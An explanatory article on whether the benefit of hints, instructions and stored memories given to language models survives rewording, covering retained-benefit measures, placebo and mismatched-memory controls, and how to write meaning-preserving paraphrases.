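# Robustness of in-context cues and memories in language models under rewording

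## What it means for a cue to survive rewording

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to come next. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that were trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model's output depends on its parameters, which are set during training, and on the text it is given. Most people can change only the text. They add a cue, such as a hint, an instruction or a note from an earlier session, and the answers often get better. The cue is robust under rewording if the improvement lasts when somebody puts the same content in other words.

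Language models process text as tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* describes a token as a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and says that English tokens average roughly four characters. Capital letters and spaces affect how text is divided, so "red" and "Red" can become different tokens. Two sentences that a reader takes to be the same are therefore different inputs to the model, which treats them alike only to the extent that it learned to in training.

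A prompt is the text that a person or a program sends with a request. The context is everything the model can use as it writes the next token: the prompt, the earlier turns of the conversation, the results of any commands it has run, and its own output so far. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the context can contain.

A new session starts with an empty context, so anything that should carry over has to come in as text. Users type in hints, and software pastes in memories it saved earlier. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code starts every session by loading instruction files that people write, along with up to 200 lines of an index to notes that the model writes for itself. (An agent is a model that repeatedly issues a command, takes in the result and chooses the next command.) Other systems search for the memory that fits the task. In *Memory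 Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent first wrote a short plan for the task. Software then compared the plan with a pool of stored memories and put the three most similar ones into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else.

An in-context cue is any text placed in a model's context that changes its answer. A supplied memory is a cue in the form of a stored record of a fact, event or lesson, which a person or program inserts. The wrapper is the text around a cue that introduces or labels it, such as "Notes from earlier sessions:". A rewording, or paraphrase, is a change of wording meant to keep the meaning.

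Many comparisons don't test rewording alone because they change a cue's content as well as its form. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) compared two ways of reminding an agent of functions it had written earlier. A list of their names, inputs and behaviour raised the rate at which the agent reused them. The complete source code did not raise it; the rate was 29.2%, compared with 30.0% with no reminder. But the list left out most of the code and came with encouragement to reuse the functions, so the two reminders differed in content as well as form.

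### One lesson in three wordings

Suppose a coding agent repairs more bugs when its context contains one sentence of advice from an earlier task. Here is the sentence, followed by two rewordings.

- Original: "Before you submit a fix, write a short test that reproduces the bug and make sure it passes."
- Close rewording: "Before you hand in a fix, write a small test that reproduces the bug and check that it passes."
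- Distant rewording: "Start every repair with a small script that triggers the failure; hand the patch in once that script runs cleanly."

The close rewording keeps most of the original's words. The distant one keeps only "a", "that" and "the".

The example is invented, but it has a real counterpart. Kim and colleagues gave an agent running on GPT-5-mini short lessons drawn from other kinds of programming task. The average share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 0.523 to 0.560 across six benchmarks. One lesson, from a competitive programming problem, recommended quick self-contained tests to validate a fix. With that lesson in context, the agent fixed a bug in the web framework Django that it had failed to fix without it. Most of the gain came from advice about procedure, like the example above, and very little from transferred algorithms. Such advice can be phrased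 in many ways.

### Benefit and retained benefit

Write S(c) for the agent's score with cue c in its context, and S(0) for its score on the same tasks with no cue. The benefit of the cue is the difference:

B(c) = S(c) − S(0)

If c′ is a rewording of c, the retained benefit is the benefit of the rewording divided by the benefit of the original:

R(c′) = B(c′) / B(c) = [S(c′) − S(0)] / [S(c) − S(0)]

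Suppose the agent solves 40 of 100 tasks with no lesson, 52 with the original, 49 with the close rewording and 43 with the distant one. The benefits are then 12, 9 and 3 tasks, so the close rewording retains 75% of the original's benefit and the distant one 25%. Comparing raw scores would make the distant rewording look much more effective, because 43 is 83% of 52, but the agent solves most of those 43 tasks without any lesson. The ratio of benefits exceeds 1 when the rewording works better than the original, and is negative when the rewording works worse than no lesson.

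The ratio is unreliable when its denominator, the measured benefit, is small, as it often is. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 100 real software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified, and it solved 73 without the lessons and 77 with them. If rewording the lessons lowered the score to 75, the retained benefit would be 50%, but that figure would rest on a difference of two tasks. On Aider Polyglot, another of their benchmarks, the score was 0.470 both with and without the lessons, so there was no benefit to retain and the ratio is undefined. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an agent whose software reminded it of its last finding. The agent solved 47 of 98 tasks with the reminder and 48 without, and simply rerunning a task changed the outcome about one time in five. That reminder had no measurable benefit, so it can't be used to test whether a benefit survives rewording. Before testing rewordings,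 researchers need to show that the original cue has a benefit clearly larger than the variation between identical runs.

### How the question arose

Research on wording began with instructions rather than memories, and with an attempt to show that the meaning of an instruction mattered less than people assumed. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to put around the two sentences. Some were sensible instructions ("Are we justified in saying that...?"), some described a different task, and some were irrelevant, such as a remark about how long to boil bonito flakes. They then trained models on between 4 and 256 examples set in these templates. The models learned just as fast with the irrelevant templates as with the instructive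 ones. They did far worse with no added text, so the templates helped, but not in the way instructions help a person.

The same experiments also found the opposite problem. Models that had to answer "yes" or "no" learned much faster than models that had to answer "agree" or "disagree", though the two pairs mean the same here. T0++, a model trained on a very wide range of instructions, was the one partial exception to the general picture. With no examples to learn from, it scored differently on every category of template, but it still reached 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same score as with a proper instruction.

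In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested worked examples in the context, each an input with its correct label. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, accuracy fell by 0 to 5 points across six models, each used in two ways. In a follow-up, they made every label wrong and measured how much of the gain from having examples remained, an early use of the retained-benefit idea. In three settings, 92%, 100% and 97% of the gain remained. In a fourth, GPT-J on classification tasks, performance dropped by nearly 10%. The examples helped mostly by showing the set of possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. These tests changed the content of the examples and kept their form, which is the reverse of a paraphrase.

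Later work held the meaning fixed and varied the surface form of the prompt. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only formatting, such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. For one model, LLaMA-2-13B, the gap between the best and worst format reached 76 accuracy points. The median gap over 53 tasks was 7.5 points, but they sampled only ten formats per task, and testing more could only have widened the gap. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, varied the wording of instructions on a much larger scale, with about 5,000 paraphrases, 20 models and 39 tasks. In their most striking case, changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

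Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) dispute the size of these swings in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tracing much of it to rigid scoring that marks correct answers wrong. Newer models seem steadier under paraphrase, though not uniformly. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had a model reword the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that scores dropped by an average of 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 but 5.66 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos and similar noise lowered both models' scores more than rewording did. They caution that a paraphrase written by a model may be easier for models to process than the original, which could help explain why the 0.38-point drop is so small.

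Nearly all of this concerns the wording of the task itself, which the model needs. A supplied memory is optional, and its benefit may be only a few points. Kim and colleagues' lessons added 3.7 points for GPT-5-mini, while formatting alone made a median difference of 7.5 points in Sclar and colleagues' tests. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a wording effect that looks modest on a benchmark could be as large as a memory's entire benefit.

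### When it matters in practice

Whether a cue survives rewording matters whenever the model will receive different wording from what was tested. Users are the obvious source of variation. One person types the lesson about tests in a full sentence and another in four words, and a benefit measured with the developer's own phrasing is weak evidence that either version will help. The developer can't solve this simply by recommending the best phrasing. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that 54% of the variability in models' performance on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, so a phrasing that helps on one question often hurts on the next.

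Models also reword their own notes. When the index of notes in Claude Code nears its size limit, the software reminds the model to shorten it and to merge or drop stale entries. A lesson may go through several of these rewrites without a person reading the new wording.

A related problem arises when a prompt moves unchanged from one model to another, since its wording may have been tuned to the old model. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's success with one model is only a weak sign that it will suit another, and Anthropic offers an automatic audit that checks for, among other things, instructions written for older models. Memories also seem to help less when they come from another model. On three benchmarks, GPT-5-mini's average rose from 0.515 to 0.543 with lessons it had written itself, to 0.528 with lessons by Qwen3-Coder and to 0.518 with lessons by DeepSeek V3.2. The lessons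 differed in advice as well as wording, so wording may explain little of the shortfall.

Robustness to rewording doesn't matter in practice when a developer embeds one fixed prompt in a product and sends it word for word to one fixed model. For that situation, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend trying many phrasings, keeping the one that scores highest, and confirming the choice on fresh examples. A wording-dependent cue, one whose effect disappears when its words change but its meaning stays the same, is adequate there.

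### Two inferences to avoid

Even if the distant rewording retains only a quarter of the benefit, that does not prove the agent was merely reacting to a familiar phrase. The rewording may have dropped information that the agent was using, in which case the agent was responding closely to the meaning. For example, in a project with an established test suite, the word "test" indicates where the new file belongs and which command runs it, while "script" does not. The agent may also have understood the advice but been unable to act on it. Webson and Pavlick make a similar point about people, who can understand an instruction perfectly and score no better for it, because the task is too hard or because they choose to ignore the instruction.

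The opposite mistake is to take survival as proof that the model used the meaning. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which one component receives verbal descriptions of a curve's shape. Paraphrasing the descriptions changed the mean squared error by at most 0.002, and the paper infers that the forecaster responds to their semantic content. This may well be true, but the paraphrase result alone can't rule out that the forecaster ignored the descriptions or relied on a few words common to both versions, since the error would be stable in those cases too. The bonito flakes show how much text with no relevant meaning can help. To call the lesson about tests a meaning-dependent cue, one whose effect follows its meaning across different wordings, an experimenter would also have to show that the benefit disappears when the meaning is removed.

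*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether paraphrasing a dilemma changes a model's choice. In one dilemma, rain begins to fall on a dog in a waterproof coat and an unframed watercolour, and the model must choose which to attend to first. Across 262 pairs of original and paraphrased dilemmas, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in their choices. The paper takes this as evidence of robustness to the rewrites it tested, but states that the result does not establish that arbitrary rewording would have no effect.

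## Checking that the memory itself produces the benefit

The benefit S(c) − S(0) compares a prompt containing a cue with one whose cue slot is empty. Besides the cue's content, the first prompt has extra length and something labelled as a memory. If either of these produces the gain, the gain will survive almost any rewording, and the cue will look robust for reasons unrelated to its content.

Controls fill the slot with other text. The agent in the earlier example solved 40 of 100 tasks with no lesson and 52 with the lesson about tests. Suppose it solves 42 when the slot holds an irrelevant paragraph of the same length (a placebo text) and 46 when it holds a real lesson saved from some other task (a mismatched memory). The benefit then splits into three parts:

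S(c) − S(0) = [S(c) − S(mismatched)] + [S(mismatched) − S(placebo)] + [S(placebo) − S(0)]

12 = 6 + 4 + 2

Adding any text helps the agent solve two more tasks, any real lesson adds another four, and this particular lesson adds six more. Suppose the agent solves 46 tasks with a reworded version of the lesson, which means it retains 6/12, or 50%, of the benefit. A lesson from an unrelated task also gets the agent to 46, so the rewording may have preserved nothing specific to the original lesson.

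The parts always add up to the total, but they are only as reliable as the controls. If the irrelevant paragraph lowers performance, its term becomes negative and another term grows to compensate.

### No memory

Comparing runs with and without the memory can show that there is a gain to explain, provided the tester didn't choose the memory because it did well in those same runs. *VibeMemBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 111 coding tasks from 90 software repositories, each paired with notes from earlier work on the same repository. It includes only tasks where some set of notes helped one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and pairs each task with the notes that helped most. In the runs used for this selection, the notes raised that model's success rate from 43.2% to 78.6%. With the same notes, five other models gained between 0 and 4.5 points, and all five confidence intervals included zero. Differences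 between the models may explain part of the gap. But with only four runs per task in each condition, choosing the largest improvement also favored notes that had lucky runs. *VibeMemBench* treats the DeepSeek-V4-Flash gain as a record of the selection, not as a result.

A difference of zero can also be misleading. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) stored web pages that an agent had visited and tested whether they helped a model answer later questions. When they paired pages with questions from the same domain without checking that the page was relevant, the model failed about 80% of the pairs both with and without the page. Such pairs can't show whether a page is useful. When a model already solves a task every time, a memory can't raise its success rate, and even the selected notes in *VibeMemBench* lowered it in about a quarter of those cases.

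The two conditions should also be run in the same session. Yang and colleagues got the same result every time they repeated a request within a session, but when they resent 1,124 no-memory requests unchanged a day later, 82 scores changed.

### Placebo text

When a memory improves accuracy over no memory, the gain may come only from the added text. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of random letter strings before benchmark questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 8.5 points from a baseline of 57.2%. A memory that produced the same gain would look successful if it were compared only with no memory.

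VibeMemBench tested whether the notes themselves produced the benefit by replacing them with six everyday sentences, such as that a cat is sleeping on the sofa or that the library is closed on Mondays. None of the three models given these sentences improved. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success rate fell by 3.4 points, and those of GLM-5 and Kimi K2.7 Code fell by 0.7 points each, though the intervals for all three changes included zero. The real notes had changed the same models' rates by 0, +2.4 and +4.5 points.

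The paper concludes that added text alone reproduces none of the gains. This is true of the point estimates, but the placebo interval for GLM-5 extends to +4.1 points, which would be enough to account for the model's entire gain from the notes. The gains from the notes are also not clearly different from zero, so the notes may have no benefit.

The dumpling passage is more informative about the length of the runs. With the notes, GLM-5 took 10.9 fewer steps per run and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 2.7 fewer. With the dumpling passage, which had nothing to do with software, they took 7.8 and 3.2 fewer, so most or all of the reduction did not depend on what the notes said. Only Kimi's reduction seemed to depend on the notes (2.2 steps, compared with 0.1 for the placebo).

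A placebo also shows how much of an apparent benefit is due to chance. On tasks that a model hadn't solved in all four runs without memory, the placebo passage about dumplings brought a net 6 to 10 extra successes, depending on the model, while the notes brought 25 to 31. The passage contains nothing that would help fix bugs, so its gain probably arose because a model that fails partly by chance tends to do better on the next attempt, whatever its context contains. Anyone who tests memories only on tasks that a model has failed will count this improvement as a benefit of the memories unless they subtract the gain from a placebo.

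*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) used a placebo that resembled the real memories much more closely. The study tested how a short memory about the user changes the sources six models cite when they answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. Every model received the same ten search results, and the memory was in a hidden message just before the question. One of the real memories was "The user identifies as a Republican," and the placebo was "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk."

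Averaged over the six models, the houseplant memory had no detectable effect on any of five outcomes. When the memory instead named a publisher that the user likes to read, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 points more often than with no memory, and 35 to 37 points more often than with the houseplant memory.

The houseplant memory did change some individual models' citations. Claude Fable 5.1 put a right-leaning outlet among its first three citations 20 points more often, and Claude Opus 5.5's citations shifted to the right by 0.133 on a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning). Both p-values were about 0.02 before correction for multiple tests. Six models and five outcomes make 30 comparisons, of which one or two should fall below 0.05 by chance, so these shifts may well be noise. They still matter for claims about single models, because a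 memory about the user's distrust of mainstream media moved Opus 5.5's citations by 0.17, only slightly more than the houseplant memory did.

An irrelevant text can also do harm, which makes the real memory look better than it is. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) tested an agent that works from a digest of the earlier state of its task. The experimenters replaced the digest's entries with invented, irrelevant ones and kept its format, position and length. In all 20 repetitions, the agent looked up more information with the fake digest than with the real one, and on average it looked up 18% more than with no digest. This may have happened because the entries were irrelevant or because they were inconsistent with each other. Either way, comparing only the two digests would have counted the extra lookups caused by the fake one as a benefit of the real one, so a placebo also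 needs to be compared with no memory.

### Matching length and position

The VibeMemBench passage did not match the notes in length, which the paper acknowledges as a limit of the control. Length probably matters, so a short placebo is a poor substitute for a long memory. When Zhang and colleagues varied their made-up text from 10 to 10,000 tokens, even ten tokens changed some answers, and longer texts generally had larger effects. Short and long texts also affected different questions. For GPT-5.4, the effects of the shortest and longest texts had a correlation of only 0.08 across questions.

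Position also matters. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, moving the stored page within the context changed whether it helped, hurt or made no difference in about 10% of cases. Pages that contained the answer raised accuracy by 43 points at the beginning or end of the context and by 30 points in the middle. A memory at the end could therefore beat a placebo in the middle because of its position alone.

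In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, the prompts with and without the memory contained the same four irrelevant pages, so that the no-memory prompt was never empty. The prompt with the memory was longer, however, and the researchers note that they had no length-matched placebo. A follow-up came close to providing one by padding the no-memory prompt with more irrelevant pages until the two prompts were the same length. Pages that contained the answer still raised accuracy by 35 points, the same as in the main experiment.

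### Mismatched memory

Even a perfectly matched placebo differs from a memory in topic, vocabulary and style. If the memory helps more than the placebo, some of its content matters, but perhaps any memory on the subject would have helped as much. Researchers can test this with a mismatched memory, which is a real record from the same system that belongs to another task or user.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) let an agent work until the software first replaced its context, then continued the task from that point in three ways: with the agent's own notes, with blank notes, and with notes of the same length from a different task in the same environment. Averaged over four environments, the success rate was 14.1 points lower with blank notes than with the agent's own notes, and 11.5 points lower with mismatched notes. The mismatched notes therefore preserved 2.6 points, or 18%, of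 the benefit.

That calculation assumes that the wrong notes merely failed to help. If they also misled the agent, for example by making it look for files from another task, then the harm offset some of the benefit of having notes at all, so the true generic share is higher than 18%.

General advice creates the opposite problem. A mismatched memory, taken from a different bug, may also include the advice to write a test before submitting the fix. If it works as well as the original, the benefit may still come from the meaning, because both memories contain the same useful advice. Someone has to read the mismatched memories before concluding that content is irrelevant.

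Sometimes, though, the right content contributes little. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, gave a video-prediction model a memory from the wrong scene and found that it recovered 93% of the benefit of the correct one. A comparison with no memory would have shown a large gain without revealing that retrieving the right scene barely mattered.

Yang and colleagues turned the mismatch round by keeping the memory and changing the question. They call the effect of a memory m on a task t its task-conditioned utility:

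ΔU(m, t) = R(F + m, t) − R(F, t)

Each of 60 stored pages was paired with questions whose answers it contained and with matched controls, which were questions of the same type whose answers it did not contain. Answers scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the gain from a page was the mean score with the page minus the mean score with irrelevant filler in its place. Averaged over the 60 pages, the gain was 0.33 higher on the questions the page answered than on the controls (95% interval 0.21 to 0.46). The page was the same in both cases, so its length and style can't explain the difference on their own.

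The researchers had used the correct answers to find pages that contained them, which makes the result less surprising. They describe it mainly as a check that the method detects an expected effect. To test whether this selection had created the effect, they asked the model, without giving it the correct answer, whether a page contained the information needed to answer a question. On 32 new pairs found this way, accuracy rose from 15.6% without the page to 50.0% with it. On 42 control pairs, it fell from 14.3% to 11.9%.

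These gains were for recalling facts. On two coding benchmarks, stored memories had no measurable effect, even when provided in full. A model could also benefit by copying, because a page that contains the answer usually states it word for word. To find out whether the benefit comes from the wording or the meaning, a tester has to change the meaning while keeping the words.

### Random content

Unlike a placebo, random material has no sensible content at all. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models factual questions and started each answer for them with the first token of the correct answer. This raised average accuracy on three English benchmarks by about 18 points, while a random token in the same place lowered it by 22.7 points.

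The random token rules out the possibility that starting the answer with any token helps. However, it is not a neutral baseline, because it forces the answer to begin with something unrelated. The correct token scores about 41 points higher than the random one, which is more than twice the actual benefit. When a memory beats random text by a wide margin, much of that margin may likewise come from the random text making answers worse.

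Two further controls, run on Llama 3.1 models, show that the gain depends on the first token matching the answer. A plausible but wrong first token, taken from the model's most likely candidates, lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points. A generic opening ("Given the question, my answer is:") changed accuracy by less than one point in either direction.

The cue still reveals part of the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. Each token served once as the right cue and once as the wrong one, which cancels out any effect of the token itself. The models were more certain of their continuation after the right token than after the wrong one in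 60 to 67% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

The same exchange would work for supplied memories. If task A receives task B's memory and task B receives task A's, any general advantage of one memory, such as being longer or better written, helps the matched and mismatched conditions equally. The words of the original memory could also be scrambled, but the result is harder to interpret, since the benefit could disappear because the meaning is missing or because the gibberish disrupts the model.

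### How a stable average hides changed answers

A placebo can change individual answers without changing the average score. If irrelevant text makes five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right in a set of 100, accuracy stays the same even though ten answers have changed.

Zhang and colleagues measured this on four benchmarks with eight models, using ten different passages of made-up words. For each question i they estimated Δᵢ, the accuracy with the irrelevant text minus the accuracy without it, from 20 attempts in each condition. The ordinary average lets positive and negative changes cancel, so they also averaged the sizes of the changes and ignored their signs:

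Average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

Instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and adding the made-up words did not change its average. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.7 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops, but other questions improved enough to balance the losses. The model's instability was 4.3 points. Both the 19.7-point and 4.3-point figures exclude the amount the researchers expected from random sampling.

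The affected questions differed between models. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so the questions that flipped for one model didn't help predict which would flip for another. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not in which direction. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Giving GPT-5.4 even a little reasoning sharply reduced the instability but didn't remove it.

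This weakens a common kind of evidence for memories, in which a model fails a single task without the memory and solves it with the memory. For example, Kim and colleagues' agent fixed a Django bug only after receiving a lesson about quick tests. The lesson may well have helped, but ten thousand tokens of nonsense also turn some failures into successes. To attribute a particular success to a memory, a tester would have to run that task many times with the memory, with a matched placebo and with neither.

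| Outcome of the controls | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The memory does no better than no memory | There is no demonstrated benefit, so a rewording test has nothing to measure. If the model always fails or always solves the tasks, the memory might still help on others. |
| The memory beats no memory, but a matched placebo does equally well | Added text is enough to explain the gain. |
| The memory beats a matched placebo, and the tester has not tried a mismatched memory | Content matters, but another memory of the same kind might work as well. |
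| A mismatched memory does as well as the right one | The gain comes from something the two share, such as their format, their subject or a piece of general advice. |
| The memory beats no memory, a matched placebo and a mismatched memory | Content specific to this memory produces at least part of the gain, and rewording it is a meaningful test. |
| The placebo or random text does worse than no memory | The inserted text does harm, so its gap to the memory overstates the benefit. |
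| The placebo leaves the average unchanged but changes single answers | Claims about the average can stand. A single success with the memory proves little without repeated runs. |

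## Writing rewordings that keep the meaning

Testers can start rewording a memory once the controls show that its content produces at least part of the benefit. A rewording has to change enough words to make the test worthwhile but keep the memory's meaning. Rewordings in published tests often change the meaning.

### Which text to reword

A prompt that contains a supplied memory has at least four layers: the memory, its wrapper, the user's request and the general instructions. In the running example, these are the lesson about tests, a label such as "Notes from earlier sessions:", the bug report and the agent's standing instructions. A tester who rewords two layers at once can't tell which change caused a drop. The layers also interact, because rewording the bug report changes how many words it shares with the lesson.

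Rewording only the lesson or its wrapper leaves the baseline S(0) unchanged, since the prompt without the lesson contains neither. Rewording the bug reports or the general instructions does change that prompt, so the tester has to measure S(0) again. Suppose that reworded bug reports lower the agent's score from 40 tasks to 36 without the lesson, and from 52 to 48 with it. The lesson still adds 12 tasks, so it retains its whole benefit. Subtracting the old baseline of 40 from 48 would give a benefit of only 8 tasks, or 67% of the original, because the drop caused by the harder bug reports would be attributed to the lesson.

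Most published tests reword the request or the instructions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* rewords its dilemmas and keeps the system message fixed. Another of its experiments comes closer to rewording a cue, because it edits principles such as "living beings come before property" where they appear in a model's own reasoning. In three Qwen models, neutralizing these principles lowered the share of choices in favor of the person or animal by roughly 10 to 15 points, while paraphrasing them did not. This is the pattern we would expect if the cue's effect depends on its meaning.

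### How far to go

A paraphrase can differ from the original by a single synonym or share no words with it. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". A cue could survive a swapped synonym but fail when every word changes, so it helps to test several degrees of rewording.

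| Degree | The lesson about tests | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Before you submit a fix, write a short test that reproduces the bug and make sure it passes." | |
| Synonyms | "Before you hand in a fix, write a small test that reproduces the bug and check that it passes." | A few words |
| New syntax | "Submit a fix only after you write a short test that reproduces the bug and make sure it passes." | The construction, but hardly any words |
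| Full rewrite | "No patch goes out until you have built a small check that triggers the failure and seen it run cleanly." | Words and construction |
| Indirect description | "Before your change leaves your hands, build the little program that would have caught this mistake, and see it turn green." | The agent must also infer that the program is a test and that green means it passed |

If the benefit of a cue or memory falls when synonyms replace its words but remains when only its syntax changes, the benefit probably depends on particular words.

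The distant rewording in the original example ("Start every repair with a small script...") would not qualify as a full rewrite. It requires the agent to write the script before starting the fix, whereas the original lesson only requires a test before the fix goes in. An agent that follows the rewording works in a different order, which alone could change its score.

Unlike a paraphrase, an indirect description requires the model to work out what the text refers to. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, compared the two on 100 questions from MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase that used entirely different wording but required the same knowledge, and an indirect version that replaced the names of key people or things with a description of a related property or event. Averaged over six models,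 accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

The paper interprets the drops as a sign that models rely on question wording they saw in training. That could explain a drop on valid paraphrases. But an indirect question about "the emperor who lost at Waterloo" also requires the model to identify Napoleon, and a model could fail at that step without ever having relied on the original wording. The gap between the two drops also differed by model. DeepSeek-V3 lost 10.4 points on the paraphrases but only 6.2 on the indirect versions, while Llama-3.3-70B lost about 14 points on both.

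The exact figures are open to doubt. The methods section describes no check that the variants kept their meaning or their correct answers. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases it had written than on the originals, which may mean that a model's own phrasing is easier for it to answer. On indirect versions, accuracy fell most in law and ethics, by 19.8 points each, and the answer to a law question can depend on a single term that an unchecked rewrite might change. The breakdowns by subject and by model also give different average accuracies on the original questions, 66.0% in one and 61.5% in the other, though both cover the same six models and subjects of about equal size.

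### What has to stay word for word

Names, numbers, commands, file paths and thresholds should stay the same at every degree of rewording. If a lesson tells the agent to run a particular test file with a limit of 30 seconds, "run the date tests quickly" leaves out the file and the time limit, and the agent needs both. In a project with an established test suite, even the full rewrite should keep the word "test". Rewordings should also keep the labels a model must answer with, which made a large difference in Webson and Pavlick's experiments.

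Changing a small word can alter the meaning as much as changing a name. Wahle shows that deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice while leaving almost all of the wording intact. He also points out that "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" can be interchangeable when the context makes clear which animal the speaker means, but disliking chihuahuas doesn't imply disliking dogs. Replacing a specific term with a general one may therefore be valid in one memory and wrong in another.

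Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, show how to apply such a list to a long set of instructions. They used a small Gemini model to rate how exposed 18,797 work tasks are to automation, on a scale from 0 to 3. To test whether the ratings depended on the wording of the system prompt, they had GPT-5.4 write three new versions with different wording, sentence structure and section order. They kept the field names that the model had to use in its output, the permitted values, the numerical thresholds and the consistency rules, such as the rule that a task with no route to automation must be rated 0 or 1. Changing a field name could have made answers unreadable to the software that collects them, which would have looked like sensitivity to wording.

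The researchers ran each of the three new versions of the prompt on 1,000 tasks. The versions agreed with the original prompt on whether a task was exposed (a rating of 2 or 3) 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the time. Between 96% and 98% of ratings were within one level of the original. The sample contained equal numbers of tasks from each level, so half of them started at 1 or 2, where a shift of one level can change whether a task counts as exposed.

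Not all of the disagreement comes from the wording. The original labelling ran at a temperature of 1.0, which lets a model give different answers to the same prompt, so some labels would probably have changed if the original prompt had been run again. But the ratings from the three new versions were closer to one another than to the original ratings, and for 99.8% of tasks all three lay within one level of each other. GPT-5.4 wrote all three versions, so they may share a style that the original lacks or leave out something it includes. Rewordings from several writers would make this easier to detect.

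### Rewordings that change the task

A rewording can look like a paraphrase but change the request. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe an alien creature and had three other models judge how many of ten biological features differed from what is typical on Earth. The baseline prompt was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." They wrote five alternatives by hand, avoiding words such as "extraterrestrial", which might be read as a request for strangeness, and "animal", which would narrow the category.

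Even so, the alternatives differ in content. In one, the living being must have "evolved" on a planet other than Earth, a requirement that isn't in the baseline. This rules out a robot or a visitor from elsewhere, and it may direct the model toward biology. That prompt averaged 5.5 out of 10 across the ten models, compared with 4.1 for the baseline. Another alternative, worded as "an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", doesn't mention evolution and scored 6.5. Every model scored higher with it than with the baseline.

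Only these two prompts mention Earth. The other three alternatives averaged between 4.3 and 4.6. Mentioning Earth may lead a model to contrast its creature with life here, and "organism" covers far more than "creature" usually does. The prompts differ in several ways, so we can't tell from the scores which word caused the difference.

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen counted two wordings as stable if they ranked the models in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of at least 0.9) and changed a model's score by no more than one point on average. Only one of 15 pairs, the baseline and "Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet," met both conditions. They conclude that the scores are sensitive to wording, but note that noise may have contributed, since each model produced only ten descriptions per alternative wording. Where the prompts ask for different things, the score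 may also change because the model correctly followed the new request.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, tested which kinds of rewording matter most by applying 26 types of change to the instructions for 120 tasks and running them on five models. By their main measure, changes of vocabulary had the largest median gain (1.26%), followed by changes of syntax (1.19%). But when they broke the results down by kind of task, changes in word form had the largest effects, with average gains of 21.5% for writing questions and 17.5% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

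Changes in word form include changes of modal verb, such as from "should" to "must", which makes an instruction stronger. Their effects also varied between models. In summarization, they raised Command R+'s score by 23.6% and lowered LLaMA 3 8B's by 16.4%.

The median gain includes only the paraphrases that beat the original, so it doesn't estimate the effect of an average rewording. In one worked example, a model had to write a title for a review of cat food. With the original instruction, its title scored 0.33 for word overlap with a reference title. Nine of the 26 variants scored higher, and only their median, 0.67, counts toward the gain. Fifteen variants scored zero, so the median of all 26 is zero. One of the fifteen was the "identity" variant, which is supposed to leave the instruction unchanged. Either the program that wrote the variants changed it anyway, or the model gave a different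 answer to the same instruction.

Several of the 26 types are not strictly paraphrases. One is labelled "non-paraphrase", and another adds or deletes material. In Wahle and colleagues' example of an addition, the instruction to write a headline becomes one to write a "concise" headline, and the score rises from 0.60 to 0.78. The extra word gives the model information about the desired answer. In another example, "Determine how people feel about this text" becomes a request to choose between positive, negative and neutral, and they credit the more specific vocabulary for the improvement. But the new version also lists the possible answers, and Min and colleagues found that much of the benefit of worked examples comes from supplying such a list.

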